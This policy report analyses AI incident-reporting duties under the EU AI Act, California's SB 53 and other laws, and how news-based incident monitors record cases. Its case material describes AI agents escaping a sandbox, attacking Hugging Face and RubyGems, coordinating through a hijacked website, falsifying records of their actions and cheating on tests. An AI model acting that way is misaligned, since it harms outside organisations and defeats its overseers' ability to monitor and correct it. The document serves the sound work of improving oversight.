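OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. Lawyers disagree about whether it had to, and the answer affects whether a company could lawfully choose not to report a similar attack. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the incident was reportable but future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required even this report.

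One source of doubt is whether the Act covers this type of harm. A break-in that copied private code is a cyberattack, so it easily fits the code of practice. To fit it under the Act's own definition, a lawyer would probably argue that it seriously harmed Hugging Face's property or exposed personal data in breach of EU data protection law. Both arguments are plausible, but they depend on details of the damage that would differ in the next case.

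The other doubt is whether the Act covers the model, since most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), sets out the case for exclusion. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A provider is a company that places a model on the market under its own name, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. These definitions suggest that an unreleased prototype has no provider with duties under Article 55. The Act's scope provision, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces as amended, likewise refers to companies "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union".

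*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) takes the opposite view, that the Act may cover models a company never releases. Recital 97, one of the introductory passages that guide how courts read the law, gives this view some support. It exempts a company's own model from the duties when the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and when people's rights are not affected. An agent that breaks into another company's servers has gone beyond an internal process, even if nobody meant it to.

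The Commission also takes a broad position. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), it told Tech Policy Press that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. This position is most convincing for a model that the company later sells, because the Act can then attach duties to its whole development. It is harder to apply to a prototype that never reaches the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on models still in testing, because the Act is product legislation built around concepts such as "placing on the market".

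A simpler reason OpenAI may have had to report is that METR attributed about 5% of the attacking agents to GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI was already offering that model in the EU in July, the exclusion for unreleased models would not cover it, and its small share of the attack would not matter because Article 3(49) sets no minimum contribution. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting.

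It seems more likely than not that OpenAI had to report this attack. If so, its initial report was due by 25 July under the code's five-day limit, counting from 20 July, when its staff found the Hugging Face credentials.

### RubyGems and the report that OpenAI did not file

OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems attack. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) on 18 September, a week after outside researchers published their findings. The spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI.

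Both Euractiv and Soares say that the Act required the missing report. In the comments Euractiv reports, the spokesperson does not explain which of the Act's four outcomes the attack led to, and Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. The case for a duty to report is weaker here than for Hugging Face, because nobody has established that the agents stole users' access keys. OpenAI also said that it could not confirm the claims about exploiting security flaws.

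Under the code, OpenAI had to report the incident within five days of becoming aware of it if the hundreds of malicious packages amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach. There is a good argument that they did, since they disrupted a service that many programmers rely on and some were built to steal credentials. OpenAI knew about the allegations by 11 September at the latest, which would put the deadline at 16 September, two days before the Commission confirmed that it had received no report. A company could reply that it is not aware of a serious incident while it is still checking whether one occurred. The drug network avoids this problem by asking for reports of suspected cases and grading the evidence afterwards.

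OpenAI also did not report an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Hennis (2026) argues in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* that the incident fell below the Act's threshold, which seems right. Euractiv infers from the pattern that OpenAI may be interpreting its reporting duty fairly narrowly. Even so, agents taking over an outside website to communicate is an important warning sign, because agents did something similar inside OpenAI before they attacked Hugging Face.

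In the RubyGems case, the AI Office received no warning through the legal channel. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and where the EU was affected. The Commission had evidently not received a full count through formal reports.

### Does a report record the capability or only the harm?

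The Commission's template for general-purpose models asks for nine kinds of information. The initial report should contain seven of them, as far as the provider knows them:

- when the incident started and ended
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the evidence of the model's involvement
- what the provider has done or will do in response
- what it recommends that the authorities do

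A later report adds a root-cause analysis, which should describe the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The report also adds related patterns from the provider's monitoring, which can include data on near misses.

None of the nine is directly about what the model was able to do. A report on the Hugging Face incident might show that agents had escaped a sandbox and coordinated an attack, if the provider described the chain of events in enough detail. But the template has no question about whether tests had predicted this, or whether an older model could have done the same. An assessor needs both facts to decide whether a capability is new. The provider is best placed to supply them, and one more question on the form would cover both.

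A drug notification describes the substance precisely enough for other laboratories to detect it, and it can be made even if no one has been harmed. The AI Office, by contrast, will normally receive a report only after serious harm or a serious breach. The provision for near misses does not change this, because providers supply that information only when it is connected to a serious incident that has already occurred.

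One advantage of the AI template is that the provider must explain how the harm came about, which is often impossible in a first drug report, and has the logs to work this out. The section on failed safeguards may also point to a remedy that doesn't change the model's abilities, such as closing an internet connection. But much of this information may arrive late, because the final report is due 60 days after the incident is resolved rather than after it began. Comments by act legal also suggest that the template lacks a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

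The two systems also differ in who sees the report. Focal points forward a drug notification to laboratories and health services so that they can search for the substance. Articles 55 and 73 send incident reports to public authorities but do not require those authorities to alert other AI companies or possible victims. If OpenAI had recognised in May that the RubyGems packages were its agents' work and reported them, the AI Office could have warned other software libraries to look for similar packages, but neither article would have required it to.

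## Mandatory reporting in US states and proposed elsewhere

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, but officials in California, where the company is based, said state law did not require a report. California was the first US state to require developers of the most capable models to report incidents, and its law had been in force for six months when the attack took place. New York and Illinois define a reportable incident in the same words as California, so their laws have the same gap.

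### What California's SB 53 requires

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies or people that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations. That threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents. Other duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

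The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

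A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

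A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), California's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A report to Cal OES need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can choose to add information later.

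The public can also file reports through the same online portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The agency must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

The reports are exempt from public-records requests. Cal OES and the state's attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering any risk to trade secrets or security. Everyone else must rely on an annual summary of combined, anonymised incidents, first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary may contain little more than counts, because so few companies train frontier models that readers could probably guess which one a detailed account described. A count of zero would mean only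 that Cal OES had reviewed no qualifying incidents.

Developers above the revenue threshold must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. According to CalMatters, state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told legislators that companies would submit these assessments confidentially instead of publishing them.

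The summaries do not depend on an incident, so they could reveal a dangerous capability before anyone gets hurt. This makes them closer to a drug notification than the incident reports are. However, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns that if a company has to report only when it carries out a risk assessment, it has a reason to skip assessments or make them less rigorous. The paper recommends setting minimum requirements for the assessments.

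### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state Assembly hearing on 10 August 2026 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law's wording largely explains that conclusion.

SB 53's clauses on stolen weights and loss of control apply only if someone dies or is injured. Nobody did or was, so they do not cover this incident, even though OpenAI had lost control of its agents in any ordinary sense.

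The clause on catastrophic harm fits what the agents did more closely, because it covers autonomous cyberattacks and escapes from a developer's control. But the damage was far too small to qualify, since nothing suggests losses near $1 billion. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that the law leaves "gaping holes", because a very significant cyberattack might do less damage than that. Her remarks are in CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

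That leaves the deception clause, which requires no actual harm. Arnold and Llerena divide it into three tests and find each one uncertain.

They thought in July that the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but nobody outside the company knew then whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The case for deception is now stronger because METR's report, published sixteen days after the hearing, found that some agents had falsified parts of the record of what they did.

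Sources disagree about whether the law's exception for evaluations applies to OpenAI's test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exception probably does not apply, and the wording supports them. The exception covers evaluations designed to get a model to deceive its developer, but OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws.

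Arnold and Llerena consider the last test, a materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet, because an attack with limited costs and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. A reasonable counterargument is that an attack on this scale without human instructions is some evidence that a much worse one has become possible. Snow's conclusion was defensible given what the public knew in August, but METR's findings make the deception clause a closer call than the agency's statement suggests.

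The larger problem, as Arnold and Llerena point out, is that a developer must already have a good understanding of an incident to tell whether it has to report it. Determining that a model's behaviour was deceptive, or that it demonstrates a greater risk of catastrophe, requires the kind of investigation that a report is supposed to prompt. The drug network, by contrast, accepts reports of suspected cases.

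California's legislators had considered a broader reporting duty. Before the bill passed, a press release on the California State Senate website gave major cyberattacks and loss of control as examples of reportable incidents, with no mention of injury. Late amendments then limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis from September 2025.

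Lowering the harm threshold would still leave out some models. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told the hearing that one of the models involved in her company's three intrusions was not a frontier model. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with such models but does not require them to.

### What Wiener and OpenAI want changed

Wiener told KQED that he still considers the law strong but does not think the work is finished. He is more critical of Newsom's 2024 veto of his earlier bill, SB 1047, which he told Mission Local would have covered the Hugging Face breach. That bill would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down.

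OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but on 21 August it became the first major AI lab to ask for a stronger version, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

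In September, OpenAI also proposed a duty to notify victims. Its chief global affairs officer wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that companies should give prompt written notice to an organisation if their models bypass its security without permission and materially access, alter or destroy its protected systems or confidential information.

In the Medicare case, the proposed monitoring might have found the breach sooner, and the proposed notice rule would have made it harder for OpenAI to wait 29 days before contacting Services Australia. The proposals would be less useful for catching early warning signs. When OpenAI's agents used a German website as a message board, they may not have accessed anything confidential, so OpenAI might not have had to notify anyone. Notifying a victim also does not warn other companies that might be affected next. Lehane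 supports federal reporting of other serious incidents, but OpenAI is still working out which ones it should cover.

Some suspect a commercial motive. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, says the extra costs could protect established companies from new competitors. OpenAI argued much the same against state rules in 2025, telling Newsom that early-stage teams often cannot absorb compliance costs. Kimura accepts that the safeguards may be needed anyway. His objection applies much more to continuous monitoring, which takes staff and computing power, than to incident reports, which can be a few sentences long under SB 53.

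### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both apply from 2027, give developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days. But Arnold and Llerena note that both laws define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. A developer that decided the Hugging Face breach did not qualify in California would therefore reach the same conclusion in the other two states, and the shorter deadline would not apply.

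For incidents that do qualify, a 72-hour deadline gives other companies a better chance to protect themselves, but the developer will know less when it reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where a quick report would interfere with containing the damage, the law could require a simple notice first and a fuller account later. They also criticise restrictions in some state laws on sharing what agencies learn about companies' internal use of AI, because federal officials are often best placed to act on it.

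Federal law imposes no general duty to report AI incidents. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a US company may have no clear obligation to disclose alarming behaviour it discovers in testing. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state requires notice when certain personal data are exposed. Neither rule would necessarily cover an agent that escaped its sandbox and did little damage.

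Members of Congress have proposed to change this. Merken and Scarcella describe a bill that would make companies report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". The FRONTIER Act, which RadarFirst attributes to Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would combine incident reporting with transparency rules, independent audits and an emergency power for the government. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, it would override state law in three areas, fewer than an earlier bill would have.

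If incident reporting is one of those areas, Congress could close the gap in the three state laws at once, or replace them with something equally narrow. In California, Cal OES may let companies follow a federal reporting standard if the standard is at least as strict as SB 53, even if the reports go only to the federal government. Companies would then not have to report the same incident twice, but California might have to rely on federal officials to learn about incidents at companies in the state.

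### Australia's response to the Medicare breach

On 10 November 2026 Australia's government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach. The third, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is that the government should "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within fixed time limits. The reports would cover misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving AI agents, among other things.

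The Australian government has agreed only to consider the measure, which is a weaker commitment than some headlines implied. But it also plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027 and is considering requiring companies to notify it of incidents rapidly. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said a new regulator would be able to impose significant penalties.

Unlike California's, the Australian wording would cover misaligned behaviour whether or not anyone was harmed. It could therefore include an agent that took over a server inside its developer's own network. Its scope will depend largely on how the legislation defines "misaligned", since developers use the word for everything from a small unauthorised shortcut to an attack on another company.

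### Designs borrowed from other industries

Reporting systems in older industries give lawmakers some evidence about which designs work. Wei and Heim studied nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They identified seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system has to make. The table applies these choices to SB 53.

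| Choice | Main options | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from incidents; holding companies accountable | Mainly learning, with fines for violations |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, victims, the public; various authorities | Frontier developers and the public, to Cal OES |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Mainly safety, plus theft of weights that injures someone |
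| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to a hazard, near miss, harm | Mostly harm; some deception without harm |
| Enforcement | Mandatory, voluntary | Mandatory for frontier models, voluntary for others |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Sharing among officials and an anonymised yearly summary |

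Researchers estimated that American aviation's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports come through one main channel, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of reports and add information to another 7%. A system that accepted reports from only one group would therefore miss some incidents and lose details about others.

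AI incidents will be harder to capture as completely as bird strikes. A pilot usually knows when a bird has hit the plane, but Services Australia did not know that an AI agent had entered its portal. Extra reporting channels would help most when people outside the company have the evidence, as they did with RubyGems.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends combining mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports from people and groups outside the mandatory rules, and reports from the public and journalists. It found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. It therefore calls for one national standard for what each report contains, and for an independent agency to investigate the causes of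 major incidents, as transport investigators do after a crash.

The events of 2026 support combining a legal duty to report with an official body that accepts reports from outsiders. Probably only a legal duty could have made Google disclose Gemini's break-ins sooner, and the outside researchers who traced the RubyGems attack would have had somewhere official to report it.

Zaheed Kara's policy brief for the research organisation GovAI, published on 18 September 2026, responds directly to these cases. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* makes seven recommendations:

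- require companies to report near misses
- cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer
- specify which data developers must preserve
- try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly
- require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry

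The recommendations on tracing agents and preserving data may be the most useful, because a reporting duty achieves little if nobody can tell whose agent caused an incident. If agents had carried a reliable identifier, RubyGems could have contacted OpenAI in May. An agent that falsifies its own records might try to remove the identifier, so the developer would need to attach it somewhere the agent could not reach.

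In a partial precedent for sharing lessons, several leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern" that could cause large-scale harm. This agreement is the closest thing in AI to a drug notification, because a company could report a dangerous capability before anyone had used it. But the agreement is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that details of how companies use it were unclear.

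### Should companies have to report near misses?

Aviation provides the clearest case for reporting near misses. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system to pass the warning to TWA.

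Near misses are far more common than disasters. Hospital studies that Wei and Heim cite found that 82% of safety events caused no injury and fewer than 1% caused a serious one. A regulator that received reports only of serious injuries would miss nearly all the events it could learn from.

OpenAI's near misses before the Hugging Face attack show how much the deadline could matter. If California's SB 53 had covered near misses, a report on the agents that had reached the internet by 26 May would have been due by about 10 June, a month before the attack. Staff discovered on 5 July that the agents had taken over OpenAI's internal software store. California's 15-day limit would have allowed a report on this as late as 20 July, a week after the attack ended, while New York's 72-hour limit would have required one by 8 July, three days before the attack began.

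An earlier report might not have prevented the attack, though. SB 53 does not give Cal OES the power to halt a company's tests, and the agency's staff would have had to see why the agents' behaviour mattered when OpenAI's own managers had not. Officials would have a better chance with reports from several companies, because they could notice a pattern that no single company could see.

The objection to reporting near misses is that officials would receive too many reports. AI models often misbehave in small ways. Before the Hugging Face attack, METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, and OpenAI's investigators had billions of agent actions to review after the attack. If every blocked command counted as a near miss, an agency could receive thousands of reports about access checks that worked and overlook the one about a check that failed. Companies that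 monitored their agents carefully would also report the most near misses and therefore look the most dangerous. Cal OES has a similar concern about breadth, and told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

Supporters of broader reporting reply that the law can specify which near misses companies must report. Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report events likely to change officials' understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. An agency with the power to update the rules could stop requiring reports of a type of event once everyone understood it. They also argue that a broad reporting duty is acceptable if each report is short.

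This is persuasive, but "likely to change officials' understanding" is too vague for a company's staff to apply quickly. Concrete triggers would work better. A company could be required to report within days if an agent got past a barrier meant to contain it, gained administrator rights nobody had given it, or reached an outside organisation's systems without permission. Companies could report blocked attempts as a quarterly count. The drug network works in much the same way, handling severe poisonings on a fast track and including routine seizures in the annual report.

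Under those triggers, OpenAI would have had to report the events of both May and July. Some near misses would still go unreported because nobody noticed them, and a few of the reports would be trivial. The trivial reports seem acceptable, since each takes only a few minutes to read.

### Should reporting protect a company from penalties?

After the TWA crash, the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the details that could identify the reporter before it shares the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes.

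The FAA can still act on a violation it discovers in another way. But a pilot who filed a report within ten days will usually avoid a fine or suspension if the mistake was unintentional and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

The argument for something similar in AI is that companies hold most of the evidence and will reveal less of it if doing so gets them into trouble. OpenAI's competitors may learn this from its experience. OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of the Hugging Face attack, including the warnings it had missed since May. On 16 November California sued the company, alleging that poor security had made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). A published list of missed warnings could support that claim. A lawyer at another AI company might now advise disclosing only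 what the law requires, which under SB 53 is very little.

Critics of safe harbours answer that penalties make companies invest in prevention. If a company could escape punishment by reporting its failures, it might report them instead of improving its security. Hugging Face and RubyGems would also have good reason to object if a company's report to a regulator prevented them from recovering their costs. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, argues that even large fines do not deter such wealthy companies and that their leaders should face criminal liability. SB 53's maximum penalty, which Merken and Scarcella put at $1 million per violation, is small for a company of OpenAI's size.

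The comparison with aviation also has limits. Aviation's confidential system mainly protects individuals who made honest mistakes, and a pilot who makes a dangerous error usually shares the danger with the passengers. An AI company can profit from moving fast while outsiders bear much of the risk. The closest equivalent to aviation's system would be a confidential channel for the engineers who run the tests, run by a body that cannot fine their employer. An engineer who saw agents passing notes to each other in May could have reported it there without waiting for managers to decide whether it was serious.

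Wei and Heim found that systems designed for both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals often require opposite designs. They suggest building separate systems. The FAA has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers. In AI, one agency could collect candid reports, and another could investigate violations using evidence it gathers itself.

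A law can also both protect and punish companies if the protection is narrow. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes shielding companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, and sanctioning them for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Australia is considering a similar mix. Its review recommended looking at protections for AI developers who disclose incidents and near misses, modelled on existing "limited use" rules, which restrict how the government can use information that companies share about cyberattacks. The review also recommended considering a new crime for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm.

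A narrow shield of this kind is probably the best option. Regulators could not use a prompt, honest report as evidence against the company that filed it, but they could still punish the conduct if they proved it from other evidence, and victims could still sue. A company that reported late or left out important facts would lose the protection. Nobody has yet shown that this would make AI companies more candid, so GovAI's suggestion of a pilot is sensible. If companies in the pilot reported no more near misses than before, legislators would have little reason to keep the shield.

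## Incident monitors built from news reports

Reporting laws depend on companies to report incidents, and the laws now in force cover only a few kinds of AI. Two public monitors use news reports instead, so they can record incidents that no company has reported to an authority. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor finds and describes events automatically. For the AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, people submit articles and editors review them.

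### How the OECD monitor works

Suppose several newspapers report that a robotaxi has hit a cyclist. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how their stories would become an entry:

1. Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, groups the stories into one "event" and tags it with topics. The OECD takes only events with AI topics, about 1,000 a day.
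2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models then classify each article separately. The most common label wins, so if two of three articles look like hazards, the whole event becomes a hazard.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country and the type of harm. It works from three articles in highly ranked news outlets.
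5. Software picks out the ten existing entries most similar to the new one, and o3-mini decides whether any of them belongs with it. If none does, the collision gets its own entry.

The process runs daily on events one to four days old. Articles that appear later are likely to become a separate entry, even if they concern the same collision. The process writes each summary only once, when the entry first appears, so the summary won't reflect what investigators find out afterwards.

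In the published method, no person checks the entries. The OECD states that it does not independently verify the articles, and the site marks its summaries as AI-generated. OpenAI released all three of the method's language models in 2024 or early 2025. Newer models could probably sort the stories more accurately, but they could not recover facts that journalists left out.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* in the first half of 2026, 14,530 entries in all. By mid-November the monitor had about 19,000. Its methodology page gives the daily intake as about 10 entries in one place and about 30 in another. Growth of nearly 4,500 entries in roughly half a year fits the higher figure better, though the OECD was also reclassifying older entries,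 which may have changed the total.

Many entries have little to do with anything an AI system did. Of the 20 newest in mid-November, 11 were hazards. They included a funding round for military drone software, the unveiling of a cruise missile and a central banker's warning about jobs. Two concerned suspicions of cheating with AI glasses in South Korean exams. Filtering out the hazards would also remove near misses, which the OECD puts in the same category.

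### The OECD's common reporting framework

In 2025 the OECD published a standard form that anyone could use to report an incident directly. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 possible fields from four existing systems, including both news-based monitors and a portal for product recalls. They kept 29, of which only seven are mandatory:

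- title
- description
- how the AI system relates to the incident
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

The date, the country, the developer, and the AI system's name and version are all optional fields. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes a woman who lost €830,000 to scammers who used deepfakes to pose as Brad Pitt. Someone could complete all seven mandatory fields for her case without saying when or where it happened or which tool made the deepfakes.

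The form has no field for whether the AI did something new. An optional field for steps to reproduce the incident comes closest, because another laboratory could follow them to see whether the model behaves the same way.

Perset and colleagues encourage national authorities to test the framework, but neither their paper nor the monitor's documentation mentions an authority that has done so. The OECD is still developing a way for the public to submit reports. Authorities that adopt the form may make more of the fields mandatory, and the model version would be a sensible first choice.

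### How the AI Incident Database chooses its incidents

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database in the hope that incident reports could improve AI safety as they had improved aviation safety, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). Anyone can submit an article. Editors then apply five questions, which Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, updated in October:

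- Is there a specific event?
- Can the editor identify an AI system?
- Did the system help cause the event?
- Was there harm, or a credible near miss?
- Is the evidence adequate?

To answer the third question, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. One adequate source is enough. The database records allegations, and the editors do not decide whether they are true.

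A near miss normally counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. The event qualifies if a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. Editors also normally exclude model errors that stay inside testing and harmless demonstrations of hacking techniques.

These rules exclude many ordinary software faults, but also some of the best evidence of new capabilities. Nobody was hurt when researchers used the drug-discovery program MegaSyn to look for toxins, so editors would probably file that discovery as an "issue", their category for concerns without a qualifying event. The notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another in May might not have qualified either if they had become known on their own.

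The database had 657 incidents in May 2024, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 about two years later, and its record IDs had passed 1,600 by late July 2026. It is roughly a tenth the size of the OECD monitor, although the two probably draw on many of the same news stories. Much of the difference is because the OECD monitor includes hazards, duplicates and general articles about AI risks.

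Editors add further articles about an event, along with later lawsuits and fines, to its existing record. They can list a separate event as a "variant" of a known incident if it involves the same system, a similar cause and similar harm. They can also treat a coordinated campaign as a single incident. They may add a record for one part of the campaign if that part is well documented and useful to find separately, but they don't create one for every post or target. A campaign with thousands of deepfake videos might therefore add one to the total, the same as a single false citation in a court filing.

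### The Hugging Face breach in both monitors

The OECD monitor has at least ten entries that cover the breach, dated between 20 July and 6 September. Seven of them show how much the details vary:

- 20 July: the OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) has no developer or model, because OpenAI had not yet come forward.
- 21 July: the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) identifies GPT-5.6 Sol and classes the breach as a disruption of critical infrastructure.
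- 25 July: the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) has the correct dates of the attack but no model version.
- 28 July: the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) identifies the system as ChatGPT, OpenAI's consumer product.
- 6 August: the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026) identifies GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model.
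- 23 August: the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) combines cases involving OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.
- 6 September: the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) joins the breach to a separate incident on a German website.

There are so many entries because of the four-day window. Each new revelation brought more articles, and o3-mini evidently failed to match them to the earlier entries. Counting the entries would give ten incidents. The 28 July entry, read alone, would lead a reader to misidentify the system involved.

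The AI Incident Database has one record, which its editors created on 22 July, according to an early Japanese version, *インシデント 1604* (2026). The current version, *Incident 1604* (2026), draws on 12 reports and has a timeline that runs to late September. The editors write "allegedly" where a claim is unconfirmed, and they note that some of the agents' attempts may not have succeeded. The OECD's entry of 21 July, by contrast, states as fact that a malfunction "directly led to a cyberattack".

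| Detail | OECD monitor | AI Incident Database | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Varies by entry: none, GPT-5.6 Sol, ChatGPT, or GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model | GPT-5.6 Sol and an "unidentified pre-release" model | About 95% of the agents used an internal research model and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Date of attack | 11–13 July in one entry | 11 July, with a timeline | 11–13 July |
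| Purpose | To cheat on a test, in one entry | Not stated, though the agents reached test solutions | Mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked |
| Capability | Coordination between agents, with no comparison to earlier models | Coordination between agents, with no comparison to earlier models | About 700 agents took part without human instructions |

Even the more careful record is out of date in places. It misleadingly calls the internal research model "pre-release", though OpenAI never meant to release it, as *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August. The record's 12 reports don't include METR's investigation, the most detailed independent account. Unlike the drug network, which grades the evidence that a patient was exposed to a drug, neither monitor grades the evidence that a particular model was involved.

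### Which incidents reach the news

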